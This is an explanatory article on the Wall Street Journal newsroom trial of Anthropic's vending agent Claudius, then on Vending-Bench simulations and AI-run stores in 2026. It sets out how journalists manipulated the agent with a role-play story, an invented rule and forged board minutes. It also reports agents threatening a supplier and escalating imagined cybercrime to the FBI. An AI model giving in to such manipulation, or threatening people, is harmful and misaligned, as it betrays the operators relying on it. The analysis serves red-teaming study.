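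Seymour Cash called the giveaway a promotion, which a shop can end at any time. If Seymour Cash had accepted Barry's compliance rule, it would have had to address the supposed violation before charging again. Stern doesn't say how much of the earlier conversation the new agents could see, so it may never have seen the rule. Either way, charging for snacks caused no trouble with the Journal.

Patterson writes that Seymour Cash restored standard pricing. Stern says Claudius also turned down requests for lower prices and special products for a while. She doesn't say how long this lasted, but it must have been less than the roughly two weeks the second version ran. This was a stricter start than Seymour Cash's record suggested, since in Anthropic's offices it had approved far more requests for leniency than it refused.

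### The false board documents

Long then returned with a PDF. According to the document, the shop was a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, and its mission "shall include fun, joy and excitement among employees of The Wall Street Journal". A public-benefit corporation commits to benefiting society as well as making money for its owners. Anthropic is one, so the claim wasn't obviously absurd. But even if the PDF had been genuine, Claudius could have pursued that mission while charging $2 for a soda.

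The PDF therefore wasn't enough to get free snacks. Long also produced board meeting minutes that named people in the Slack channel as board members. According to the minutes, the board had voted to suspend Seymour Cash's "approval authorities" and had imposed a "temporary suspension of all for-profit vending activities". Stern says the document looked very official and was obviously AI-generated.

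Claudius told Seymour Cash that Long had posted "what appear to be fabricated board meeting notes" and summarized them. According to the notes, the board had met at noon that day and suspended Seymour Cash's approval authority. The notes also mentioned a compliance investigation with outside lawyers and an unauthorized deployment at the facility. Claudius said this looked like a fraudulent attempt to take over Seymour Cash's authority and asked for immediate attention.

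Seymour Cash replied that Claudius should demand that Long get Rob, Ashley, Caitlin or Joanna to confirm the meeting on the record. If she couldn't, Claudius should publicly call the minutes fabricated. "My CEO authority stands until proven otherwise," Seymour Cash added. It also told Claudius not to accept any directive based on the minutes without "actual board member verification".

This was a reasonable first response, and more careful than anything Stern reports from the first version. But Seymour Cash chose its witnesses poorly. Rob was presumably Rob Barry, who had invented the compliance rule, and Joanna was presumably Stern, who was writing about the experiment. Seymour Cash also asked for confirmation from only one of the four and left Long to get it, so she would have needed just one colleague willing to go along with the joke.

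The demand may also have been circular. Seymour Cash asked for a board member to confirm the meeting, but the only board Stern mentions is the one in Long's minutes. If Seymour Cash got the four names from there, it was relying on minutes it was treating as possibly fake to decide who could verify them. Andon Labs might have initially given it a list of people in charge, but Stern doesn't mention one.

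Andon Labs and Anthropic would have been much more reliable sources, since they had set up the business and knew whether it had a board. Anyone can also look up a company in Delaware's online register, although it wouldn't have shown who the directors were. Stern doesn't report that either agent consulted any of these sources. The people running the trial had stepped in at Anthropic's office when Claudius announced that an employee had been elected chief executive, but Stern doesn't report that they did so here, where it would have spoiled the test.

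### How Seymour Cash changed its mind

Stern writes that after giving these instructions, Seymour Cash went into a "tailspin", talked things through with Claudius and accepted the board coup, after which everything was free again. The published excerpts stop at the instructions, so they don't include the messages in which Seymour Cash changed its position.

Perhaps one of the four people confirmed the meeting. In that case, Seymour Cash did what it had said it would do, and its mistake was to rely on one of the journalists for confirmation. Or perhaps nobody confirmed it, and the agents dropped the condition while talking to each other. This seems more likely from Stern's account, which describes a conversation between the agents and mentions no confirmation. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius's context window had filled up, which could explain how the agents lost track of a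 condition they had recently set.

Whichever it was, the agents recognized the false claim before they acted on it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* states that both accepted the fake resolution "without question", but the messages Stern prints contradict this. Wilkins is closer when he writes that Seymour Cash "put up a bit of a fight". Still, the agents may not have known that the minutes were fake when they gave away the stock. Claudius wrote only that the minutes appeared to be fabricated, and the agents may have come to believe in them by the time the prices changed.

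Even then, the agents didn't have to make everything free. They could have temporarily stopped for-profit vending by selling each item at cost, or by taking the products off the kiosk until the board met again, although the cabinet had no locks to keep people out. As with Barry's rule, they accepted a doubtful claim and then chose the most expensive way to comply with it.

Claudius's warning, as printed, focuses on the threat to Seymour Cash's position and doesn't mention the suspension of for-profit vending. The threat to Seymour Cash did endanger the prices, because Seymour Cash had ended the first giveaway, and without its authority the journalists would again have had only Claudius to persuade. But neither agent's published message discusses how the minutes would affect the shop's income.

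### How the two collapses differed

The first collapse happened in two steps, so the table lists Long's story and Barry's rule separately. The checks are ones the agents could have tried, whether or not they did.

| | Soviet story, first version | Compliance rule, first version | Board documents, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who made the claim | Katherine Long | Rob Barry | Katherine Long |
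| Authority invoked | None; a story about Claudius's identity | A supposed Journal rule | A supposed company mission and board vote |
| Available check | Rereading its own instructions | Asking Stern about the rule | Asking Andon Labs or Anthropic about the board |
| Published reaction | Announced the Free-for-All after more than 140 messages | Complied | Called the minutes apparently fabricated, demanded confirmation, then accepted them |
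| Change in price | Zero for two hours, as announced | Zero for everything, with no end date | Zero for everything, after Seymour Cash had ended the first giveaway |

Long's first attempt was probably the hardest, because Claudius had been instructed to generate profits in an office and so had good grounds to doubt that it was in a Moscow basement. Barry's claim concerned the Journal's internal rules, which Claudius knew little or nothing about. Stern doesn't say how many messages Barry needed, but nothing in her account suggests another conversation lasting hours. Barry also had the advantage of going second, since Claudius had already agreed to give everything away for two hours and he only had to get it to continue.

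Long had earlier told Claudius a story about what it was. With the board documents, she instead made a claim about who was in charge, much as Barry had done. She had to prepare more than he did, which may mean the newer model was harder to fool. It did notice the trick. But Stern doesn't print Claudius's reply to Barry, so the older model may also have objected to his rule before giving in.

Seymour Cash was the main new safeguard, but it had little independent information. It learned about the minutes from Claudius and could question Long only through Claudius. Anthropic had added no software in phase two to detect this kind of manipulation. Stern describes nothing else that could have kept a price above zero once the agents had persuaded each other.

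Nobody seems to have restored the prices after the second collapse. Wilkins writes that the experiment was "pretty much over" by then, and Stern reports no further sales before Andon Labs shut Claudius down.

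## How the losses passed $1,000

Claudius started with $1,000. About a week later, after giving away the console, the fish and the wine, it was "more than $1,000 in the red", according to The Wall Street Journal. Stern adds that the newsroom returned the PlayStation. But her article's headline ended with "It Lost Hundreds of Dollars", and the page for her video also puts the loss at hundreds of dollars.

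These are nearly all the public figures about the shop's money. The Journal, Anthropic and Andon Labs do not appear to have published a ledger of individual purchases and sales. Anthropic's phase-two report charts profits over time and margins on the 15 best-selling products, but both charts combine the results of several shops. For the newsroom shop, the report only refers readers to the Journal. An outsider therefore can't calculate the exact loss, though the few known figures make some explanations much more likely than others.

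### What the balance leaves out

The shop's balance changed according to a simple formula:

closing balance = starting balance + sales + supplier refunds − purchases − fees

Sales are what customers paid at the kiosk, minus refunds. Fees are what Andon Labs charges its agents for help with ordering and restocking. Stern restocked the newsroom kiosk herself and doesn't mention any fees, so they were probably small.

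The balance can fall even when the shop isn't losing money, because the formula leaves out the value of its stock. Suppose Claudius buys a box of 24 snacks for $36, or $1.50 each. Its balance drops by $36, but it now owns $36 worth of snacks. If it sells them all for $3 each, it takes in $72 and makes a profit of $36. (At that cost, $3 is the lowest price that meets the 50% margin Seymour Cash demanded in Anthropic's office.) Claudius loses money only if the snacks expire, disappear or sell for less than they cost.

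When the shop gives away a snack it bought for $1.50, it loses $1.50. If the person who took the snack would otherwise have paid $3, the shop has $3 less than it would have had, but only the $1.50 counts toward the loss of its starting money.

A shop's balance can also look healthy when it faces a large loss. In another office, the agent that had sold $50 of store credit for $1 also sold a Tesla Cybertruck for $1, according to Andon Labs. The agent then calculated that the goods would cost about $493,345, against $40 in revenue. Its account balance was still about $1,001 because it hadn't yet paid for the goods. It eventually cancelled orders.

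In the newsroom, unsold stock probably made little difference by the end of the first version, because Claudius had given nearly all of it away. The total loss was therefore close to $1,000 minus the final balance. If the balance was zero, the shop had lost about $1,000, and if it was $300 overdrawn, about $1,300.

### Two meanings of "in the red"

"In the red" can mean that an account is overdrawn or that a business is losing money. If Stern meant that the account was overdrawn by more than $1,000, it had fallen by more than $2,000 from its starting balance of $1,000, after counting any sales. If she meant that the business had lost more than $1,000 in total, the loss had used up the starting money and perhaps a little more.

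Later writers have read the phrase both ways. Wilkins writes that Claudius ended up "about $1,000 in debt", which suggests an overdraft. AdExchanger's *Anthropic’s Vending Machine Goes Rogue; OpenAI Won’t Take Its Medicine*, a news roundup for the advertising industry, reports that Claudius "spent more than twice its allotted budget", which also fits an overdraft if the budget was the $1,000. The Decoder, however, reports losses of more than $1,000. So does *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025), an entry in the AI incident catalog of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), though an AI system wrote the entry's summary.

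None of these writers seems to have had any figures besides Stern's, so counting them won't help. AdExchanger's statement wouldn't prove a large overdraft even if it were correct, because sales can recover money a shop has spent. A shop that starts with $1,000, spends $2,100 and takes in $1,050 has spent more than twice its budget but is only $50 overdrawn.

A large overdraft would also have been hard to run up. If the newsroom instructions kept phase one's rule that the shop went bankrupt below $0, the shop would have had to keep buying long after it passed that limit, while Stern approved the orders and someone else presumably paid for them. This was technically possible, because a balance kept in a database, as it was at Anthropic's office, can go below zero as long as someone pays the real bills.

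### What returning the PlayStation changed

The PlayStation was almost certainly the most expensive thing Claudius bought, though Stern doesn't name the model or the price. Sony had raised the console's US prices on 21 August 2025. PlayStation Blog's *PlayStation 5 price changes in the U.S* (2025) lists the new prices as $549.99 for the standard model, $499.99 for the Digital Edition and $749.99 for the more powerful Pro.

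All three consoles were $100 cheaper from 21 November, Video Games Chronicle reported in *PlayStation confirms its Black Friday deals, including $100 off PS5 consoles*. Gematsu's *Black Friday 2025 Deals Directly From PlayStation and Participating Retailers* (2025) lists a standard console with extras for the game Fortnite at $449.99 and a digital one at $399.99. The newsroom's first version was probably running around then, so Claudius could have ordered just before or just after the discounts began. A round figure of $500 before sales tax is halfway between the standard model's normal and sale prices.

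A full refund of $500 would largely explain the headline. If "more than $1,000" meant a total loss of $1,050, the refund would reduce it to $550, which fits the headline's hundreds of dollars. But if it meant that the account was overdrawn by $1,050, the refund would reduce the overdraft to $550 and the total loss from $2,050 to $1,550. The headline would then be accurate only if it referred to the remaining debt and ignored the $1,000 that the shop started with. That would be a strange way to describe a business's loss, so the headline better fits a total loss of just over $1,000.

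It isn't proof, though, because Stern doesn't say whether her figure was from before or after the refund, or whether the seller gave all the money back. The headline may also cover the whole three weeks, including later sales. If the total loss was $1,050, the second version could have brought it below $1,000 with only 34 sales at a profit of $1.50 each, even without a refund. Or an editor may have preferred a cautious phrase.

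### An illustrative reconstruction

The table illustrates how the purchases could have added up under each reading, and is not the shop's accounts. Nobody has published what Claudius paid for the fish or the wine, so the $30 for each is an assumption, meant to cover a betta with delivery and a few bottles of inexpensive wine. The table leaves out fees and taxes, and it assumes that Claudius gave everything away and had no sales. It uses exactly $1,000 for both readings, although Stern's figure was higher.

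| | If the total loss was $1,000 | If the account was $1,000 overdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Starting balance | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| PlayStation 5 | −$500 | −$500 |
| Betta fish | −$30 | −$30 |
| Manischewitz wine | −$30 | −$30 |
| Ordinary stock, given away | −$440 | −$1,440 |
| Balance before any refund | $0 | −$1,000 |

The $440 for ordinary stock is what remains after subtracting the three unusual purchases. At $1.50 each, that buys about 290 snacks, or roughly four for each of the 70 people in the Slack channel, which is easy to believe because the snacks were free for several days. For an overdraft of $1,000, Claudius would have had to give away $1,440 worth of ordinary goods, which is 960 snacks or nearly 14 per person. Stern would have had to load all of them by hand into one cabinet and its fridge in about a week.

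The headline and the number of snacks make a total loss of somewhat more than $1,000 the more likely meaning. The larger number is still possible. Colleagues outside the channel could also have taken items, and some of the stock may have cost far more than $1.50 an item. Any fees would also have reduced the amount of stock needed to explain the overdraft.

The price of the console affects the result more than the guesses about the fish and the wine do. In the first column, a standard console at the sale price of about $450 would leave $490 for ordinary stock, while a Pro at full price would leave $190. If the fish cost twice as much as assumed, the amount left would fall by only $30. Profit from earlier sales would raise it. If Claudius made $100 in profit before the giveaways began, it must have given away another $100 worth of stock to reach the same loss.

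Anthropic's first shop lost just over $200 in a month, much of it on metal cubes. Even by the smaller figure, the newsroom shop lost about five times as much in roughly a quarter of the time.

### Free snacks or strange purchases

The free snacks may have added more to the losses than the PlayStation, which got most of the attention. In the first column of the table, the snacks cost $440 and would have sold for $880 at $3 each. The next table uses those amounts to show how the first version would have ended if Claudius had avoided one mistake or the other. It leaves out the later refund.

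| | Snacks given away | All snacks sold at $3 |
|---|---|---|
| Console, fish and wine bought and given away | $1,000 loss | $120 loss |
| Console, fish and wine never bought | $440 loss | $440 profit |

The shop would have done $880 better if it had charged for the snacks, and $560 better if it had skipped the three unusual purchases. After the console was returned for a full refund, the unusual purchases had cost the shop only $60, for the fish and the wine. The snacks would then account for the other $440 of the remaining $500 loss.

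The $880 is the most the shop could have gained by charging, because people take more snacks when they are free, and some of the 290 would have stayed on the shelf at $3. But the shop would still have owned the unsold snacks. Even if none had sold, keeping the normal prices would have saved the $440 that Claudius had paid for them, at least until they expired.

Claudius spent $500 on a new PlayStation, which somebody in the newsroom might well have bought for $450. The shop would then have lost only $50. Claudius lost the other $450 by setting the price at zero.

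But buying the console also hurt the shop by using up half of its $1,000 starting balance. Claudius could have bought more than 330 snacks with that money and sold them for about $1,000. While prices were at zero, it also had no income, so it had to pay for each new box of snacks out of what was left of the starting balance, or out of somebody else's money once that had run out.

Claudius may not have noticed the losses as they happened. The newsroom's first version was based on the phase-one setup, so it probably couldn't see what each item had cost. The second version presumably could see those costs before it gave everything away again.

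### What it would have taken to recover

At a profit of $1.50 per snack, Claudius would have needed 667 sales to earn back $1,000. The second version ran for about two weeks, or roughly ten working days, so it would have had to sell 67 snacks a day, almost one for every person in the Slack channel. If the account really was $1,000 overdrawn, getting back to the original $1,000 would have taken 1,334 sales, or about 133 a day. Each snack Claudius gave away would also have cancelled the profit from one it sold.

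Neither Stern nor Anthropic has published a separate result for the second version. Stern's remark that "for a while, it worked" describes Claudius's behavior, and she gives no sales figures. The cost of the second giveaway depended on how much stock was in the machine when the agents accepted the false board documents, which is also unknown.

It isn't clear how much money the second version started with. Stern calls the $1,000 an "overall starting balance", which more likely means it covered the whole trial, but she mentions it right after describing the second version's $80 orders, so it could have been new money for the second attempt. If it did cover the whole trial, the second version took over an account with little or nothing in it, and someone had to add money or let it run up a debt before it could order anything.

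Claudius's final balance on the day Andon Labs shut it down has not been published. Some retellings obscure this by moving Stern's figure to the end of the trial. Wilkins writes that Claudius was about $1,000 in debt after the second giveaway, and The Decoder presents the loss as the total for the full three weeks. Patterson keeps Stern's timing and writes that the shop was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first phase.

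### Who paid for it

Neither Stern, Anthropic nor Andon Labs has said who paid for the goods that Claudius gave away. The AI Incident Database lists Andon Labs as harmed, and the OECD entry lists "Business" under affected stakeholders, but both are classifications of news coverage and don't establish who paid.

Andon Labs is the most likely to have paid the sellers, because it handled the entire setup in the newsroom and processed customers' refunds by hand at the machines it ran elsewhere. Anthropic may have reimbursed it, since the trial was part of Anthropic's experiment. The Journal could also have covered some of the costs, but Stern would probably have told her readers if it had. The refund for the PlayStation presumably went to whoever had bought it.

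## Why the shop failed and what critics made of it

Anthropic and Andon Labs told Stern that Claudius may have failed because its context window filled up. As instructions, conversations and history accumulated, it could more easily stray from its goals and limits. Neither company has published logs showing how full the window was when the prices fell. Outsiders can only compare this explanation, and the others Anthropic offered, with the events The Wall Street Journal reported.

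### Whether Claudius ran out of memory

Developers measure a context window in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model in the first version, could take in 200,000 tokens, according to Anthropic. Katherine Long's Soviet story took more than 140 messages. If the messages averaged 100 words, they would total about 14,000 words, or roughly 19,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the limit.

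But dozens of other people were also writing to Claudius, and the software around a model can impose a much lower limit. Andon Labs' simulated vending business had a limit of 30,000 tokens. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a 2026 podcast interview, Backlund said that the first office shop ran on almost the same code. If the newsroom shop kept that limit, Long's conversation alone would have used nearly two thirds of the tokens.

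Still, Claudius doesn't seem to have forgotten its job when it launched the Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All. It knew that it ran a shop, that the goods had prices and that dropping those prices was unusual enough to advertise. The explanation is a better fit for Seymour Cash, which apparently dropped its demand for proof of the board meeting while talking with Claudius.

By then, however, Andon Labs had changed Claudius to better handle many conversations at once. Backlund said in phase two it ran as several parallel branches, each focused on one Slack thread and sharing some memory with the others. If the newsroom's second version worked this way, each branch had less unrelated text to sort through.

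### What Andon Labs found in its simulation

Andon Labs had studied the same question nine months before the newsroom trial. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) puts language models in charge of a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It looks up products with a search engine, finds wholesalers and emails them. OpenAI's GPT-4o writes the replies, using real information about each wholesaler. The goods arrive in storage a few days after an order, and a second agent, standing in for a human worker, moves them to the machine.

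A formula determines how much the machine sells each day. It compares each price with a reference price, adjusts for the weekday, season, weather and variety of products, and adds some random variation. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold stock.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,217.93 over five runs, while a human who tried the task once, for five hours, finished with $844.05. But in one run Claude sold nothing. It thought its orders had arrived when they hadn't, failed to stock the machine and decided to close the business. When the $2 fee kept coming out of its account, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Other models failed in similar ways. They typically tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date, got an error because the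 goods hadn't arrived, and got sidetracked when they only needed to wait a few hours.

Each agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history. Backlund and Petersson recorded when that memory filled up and when the agent stopped selling anything. The table shows the averages for nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Model | Days until memory was full | Days until sales stopped | Difference |
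|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51 | 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two sets of days is only 0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Backlund and Petersson concluded that a growing amount of text could not be the sole cause of the breakdowns. In their abstract, they suggested that memory limits did not cause the breakdowns at all.

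The figure is correct, but it depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation among the other eight is about 0.81. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that full memory caused the breakdowns, because an agent that uses fewer messages per simulated day will tend to fill its memory later and also stop selling later. The differences in the last column are more informative. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory filled up, and two models stopped selling well before theirs did. But five of the nine stopped within about two weeks after their memory filled up, so the paper's results don't rule out full memory as one cause among several.

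Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with three different memory limits, and it did worse with more memory. Too much text may therefore have hurt these models even when it didn't trigger a breakdown at a particular moment. Backlund later went beyond the paper, telling Latent Space that almost the main takeaway from the benchmark was that very full context windows "crashed the models". In the same interview, Petersson noted that the benchmark's window had a constant size. An agent that broke down weeks after its memory filled up was therefore reading no more text than before.

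### Training to be helpful

In its own report, Anthropic put more weight on how the models were trained. It suspected that many of the problems came from training them to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who just wants to be nice. Petersson told Latent Space that in the first office shop, Andon Labs had wanted an entrepreneur that might stock an odd item if five other people also asked for it, but Claudius got whatever one person requested.

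This explains the direction of Claudius's mistakes in the newsroom better than memory problems do. An agent that was only losing track of things would sometimes overcharge people or refuse a sale it had already agreed to, but in the cases Stern describes, Claudius nearly always erred in the customer's favor. The journalists were pushing it to do so, but it had also been instructed to make a profit.

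Claudius's helpfulness seems to be a weakness that patient people can exploit, and a long conversation gives them more chances to do it. Helpfulness doesn't explain why Claudius began with firm refusals, or why Long needed hours to persuade it. Anthropic's phase two shop also made some money while running on models with much the same training.

Petersson told Latent Space that when two agents talk for hours, their own messages fill the context and they drift back toward being helpful assistants, however strongly Andon Labs has told one of them to care about profit. He offered this as a hypothesis about the agents at Anthropic's offices, but it is also the best available explanation of how Seymour Cash could recognize a fraud and then go along with it.

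### Guardrails, defenses and checks

Graham told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers to Claude's users, but he didn't specify which were missing. Their absence might explain why Claudius offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. It's a poor explanation for the free snacks, because giving away chips is harmless and an ordinary chatbot would have no reason to refuse to announce it.

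Anthropic also acknowledged in a footnote that it had added no sophisticated guardrails or classifiers against jailbreaks, which are messages designed to make a model ignore its rules. A classifier, a separate program that can screen for such messages, might have caught the Soviet story. It would have helped less in the second version, where Claudius itself reported the board minutes to Seymour Cash as an apparent fraud, but Seymour Cash didn't use its power to keep the prices up.

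A simpler defense would have been software that rejected any price below what the shop had paid for the item. Even if Claudius had accepted the minutes as genuine, it could not have set a price of zero. People could still have taken snacks without paying, but they would have known they were stealing. Leaving out such a rule makes sense in a test of what the model does by itself, but much less sense in a business.

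The agents also had few ways to check claims such as Rob Barry's invented rule, but the simulation suggests that more access would not have been enough. Claude 3.5 Haiku could check its inventory, did so once before a delivery arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed the supplier every day with growing threats, even though the goods were in its storage for most of that time, and eventually demanded $30,926.50 within one second.

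### A manager built on the same model

Anthropic attributed the blind spots Seymour Cash shared with Claudius to their common model. Backlund told Latent Space that when the two agents talked in Anthropic's offices, Seymour Cash tended to begin by insisting on good margins, then agree to an exception after Claudius mentioned a customer in a difficult situation, and that eventually both held the same view.

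In the case of the board minutes, the weakness the two agents shared was more a readiness to give in than a blind spot. A different model might have been more stubborn, or it might have had the same weakness, since other companies also train their models to be helpful assistants. Nobody has published a test of the newsroom setup with a different model as manager. Backlund said that newer models later divided the work between the two roles fairly well, so using the same model for both may not be a serious problem by itself.

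Helpfulness and the lack of a limit on prices together explain most of what happened. The context window may have made things worse, especially for Seymour Cash, but without the logs there is little reason to treat it as the main cause.

### Which model lost the $1,000

Wilkins, writing for the technology site Futurism, called the trial a test of Anthropic's latest version of Claude, which the caption under the article's illustration calls the company's "most advanced AI model". But the documented loss of more than $1,000 came from the first version of Claudius, which ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model Anthropic had released about nine months earlier, on 24 February 2025.

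Anthropic had much newer models by November. Epoch AI's *Claude Sonnet 4.5* dates the release of the second version's model to 29 September. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, covered the release of Opus 4.5 on 24 November, around the time the newsroom shop was running. Stern does not name Opus 4.5 as the model for either version. The mistake is understandable, because she writes near the top of her article that Anthropic had offered a newer, supposedly smarter version and names the older model only later.

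The correction does little to improve Anthropic's reputation as a shopkeeper, because Sonnet 4.5, which ranked second among the 142 models Epoch AI was tracking at its release, also gave everything away.

A later Futurism article introduced new errors. In *Vending Machine Run by Claude More of a Disaster Than Previously Known*, Landymore writes that the Journal "imitated" the experiment in December and that Claude ordered "loads of PlayStation 5s". In fact, the Journal was taking part in Anthropic's own experiment, which had started in the newsroom in November, and Claudius bought only one console.

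### Progress, disaster or advertising

Graham was delighted with the journalists, whom he called the "most eloquent red teamers that I've ever seen", and regarded everything that broke as something to fix. The best argument for his view is that for a little over $1,000, Anthropic could watch strangers lie to its agent before anybody trusted one with a larger budget. In Fox Business' *Anthropic calls for industry-wide AI safety standards*, Graham likewise argued that AI models in general should be tested early to find out "what can go wrong".

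Anthropic's own employees had already talked Claudius into giving discounts and announcing a false chief executive, so the company knew a good deal about what could go wrong when it sent Claudius to a newsroom without new defenses. *AI vending machine gets tested* (2025), a short post on the data blog FlowingData, assumes that Anthropic knew what would happen and finds the story a little less amusing for that reason. But Anthropic could hardly have predicted the forged minutes, which were a new test of Seymour Cash.

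Graham also told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse and that even this chaos was enormous progress. Results from the simulation partly support him. In August 2025, Petersson told The Cognitive Revolution that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Claude Opus 4 had made a profit in all five of their runs. Most of the models in the February paper had failed nearly every time. But no simulated customer could talk to the agent, and Andon Labs had not told the simulated suppliers to be difficult, so better scores there are almost no evidence that a model can hold out against an investigative reporter.

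Stern considered the trial "a complete disaster". Claudius had one clear instruction, to generate profits, but it gave away nearly everything it had. Anthropic could reply that her colleagues worked hard to cause this, as they had been invited to do. But Stern also thought that people would have AI colleagues, and accept them, before an AI could make money. The journalists teased Claudius and teamed up to outsmart it, and she says it became an "oddly real presence" in the group chat.

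Wilkins took the trial as evidence that the technology is "woefully underdeveloped for real-world economic tasks". That judgment holds up for unsupervised agents in late 2025, even though the second version used a newer model. Real shops have dishonest customers, and an owner couldn't trust a manager that gave away stock because of a forged document. But Wilkins goes too far in calling it a fantasy that an AI bot could make anybody a lot of money. Anthropic's own shop was already making a modest profit with human help. By June 2026, Lichtenberg reported that the office experiment had grown into AI-run stores and cafes, though their opening doesn't show that they can make a profit.

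Ploum objected to the story itself, calling it "pure advertising" for both the Journal and Anthropic. He thought its real message was that AI is funny and not very good yet, so people should get used to having it everywhere. He also thought the shop was pointless because humans stocked it, customers served themselves, and ordinary vending machines have worked without a chatbot for almost a century.

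Andon Labs' founders had conceded some of this months earlier. Backlund told The Cognitive Revolution that a fixed algorithm could run a vending machine by tracking sales and reordering automatically. Petersson said one attraction of vending machines was that everybody understands them, which helps with a "side quest" of informing the public about how close very powerful AI is.

Calling it pure advertising is still an exaggeration. There is no evidence that Anthropic paid for the coverage, and few advertisers would want a customer to describe the product as a complete disaster. Claudius also did more than a vending machine does, since it researched products and set prices, which the machine's owner normally does. Ploum is right that a snack cabinet doesn't need an agent for this, but Anthropic chose a simple business in order to test one.

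### What nearly 70 hostile customers can show

A test like this is good at finding weaknesses because only one person has to succeed. If each attempt to make everything free has a probability *p* of working, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts works is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, that chance is about 50% when 70 people try once each, and about 99.9% when they try ten times each.

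These numbers are only an illustration, and real attempts aren't independent, since the journalists could read one another's messages and learn from them. But the example shows that Claudius could be fairly hard to fool and still lose everything to 70 people with three weeks to try, so the newsroom's result can't be used to predict what would happen in an ordinary office.

The newsroom shop also lost money much faster than Anthropic's first shop, which ran on the same model. The most obvious reason is that the customers were different, though the two setups may also have differed. Anthropic said that even its own employees, who used the first shop, were "not entirely typical customers".

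Ordinary customers also have less reason to cheat the shop. Ploum mocked the journalists for spending hours to get a Coke worth a few minutes of minimum-wage work, and most people buying a snack wouldn't bother. But a PlayStation might be worth an afternoon, and a shop open to the public could attract people who cheat for money rather than for a story. The newsroom trial can't show how many such people there would be. It also can't show how a human shopkeeper would have coped with the same 70 customers, because nobody ran that comparison.

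Repeating a trick also takes much less effort than inventing it. Long had to devise and forge the board minutes, but anybody could reuse the file. In its report on phase one, Anthropic warned that agents built on similar models may go wrong for similar reasons. If a chain of shops ran on the same model, one patient customer could find a trick that worked in every branch and post it online.

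## AI-run shops and shop simulations in 2026

Graham saw the newsroom trial as a step toward agents that could make real money. If he was right, agents in 2026 should buy more sensibly, charge more than they pay and give in to customers less often. Anthropic does not appear to have published a third report on Project Vend. Most of the newer evidence comes from Andon Labs, which opened a store and a café in spring 2026 and tested newer models in simulations.

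### Petersson's claim about the office shop

Petersson gave the most optimistic account in June 2026. He said Anthropic's office shop did so well that it became boring, and told Lichtenberg that after a year, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." He also said a vending machine company could already replace its people with AI.

Petersson runs Andon Labs, so he benefits if people believe his claim. In September the company began offering Pion, the software behind its AI-run businesses, to other organizations, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Neither Andon Labs nor Anthropic seems to have published accounts for the office shop that would support the claim.

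In the spring, Backlund told Latent Space that the office shop was using the latest Sonnet model and that Claudius had become better at not quoting prices that were too low. Seymour Cash had started running its own projects, such as a mystery box, while Claudius handled the daily requests. The agents could also buy from Amazon themselves, which Claudius could not do in phase two. Once, Seymour Cash told Claudius not to buy something, but Claudius had already begun the checkout and didn't read the message until it was too late.

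Better price quotes would fix one of the shop's worst problems, but Petersson claimed much more than that the shop makes money. His claim might still be true of an office shop, where a competent agent could earn close to the maximum possible because the group of customers is fixed and there is little to decide beyond what to stock and what to charge. He was far less confident about the company's simulated business, and told Latent Space that models were still much worse at running it than a human would be.

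### Luna's store in San Francisco

Andon Market opened on 10 April 2026 on a San Francisco shopping street. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to Luna, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna's mission was to turn a profit, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times report.

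Luna chooses the stock, prices, opening hours, suppliers and employees, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*. *On Running a Real Business*, a text written in Luna's voice, adds that Luna asks the staff or "the Board" when it needs physical work done. Petersson acknowledged in an interview quoted in Slashdot's *AI That Bankrupted a Vending Machine is Now Running a Store* that people had signed the lease and helped with permits. The staff open the store, fill the shelves and watch for shoplifters. One clerk said it was almost as if he ran the store himself, alongside "an AI that has a checklist".

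Luna made strange purchases without anyone tricking it. It kept ordering candles. It also bought 1,000 toilet seat covers for the employee bathroom and then listed them as merchandise.

Its prices tended to be too high, whereas Claudius's had been too low. The Star reports that it charged $28 for a mug and $14 for a handful of pistachios. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, describes a book priced at $48 whose label gave the regular price as $25. Overcharging doesn't lose money on a sale, but a customer who sees both prices probably won't buy the book.

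The store originally had no price tags, so customers had to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices. The founders told the Times that they wanted people to interact with Luna, although Schäfer says the idea was Luna's. The staff eventually ignored the instruction not to use tags and labeled the goods with Luna's prices.

By late April the store had lost $13,000, according to The Star. Sources reports about the same figure as the amount Luna had spent, some of which would have gone on stock that was still unsold. Schäfer's figures, published in September, cover about four months, in which the store sold 800 items for roughly $25,000. Just under $62,000 of the original $100,000 remained. The computing for Luna had cost about $26,000, so the store would have lost money even if its goods had been free.

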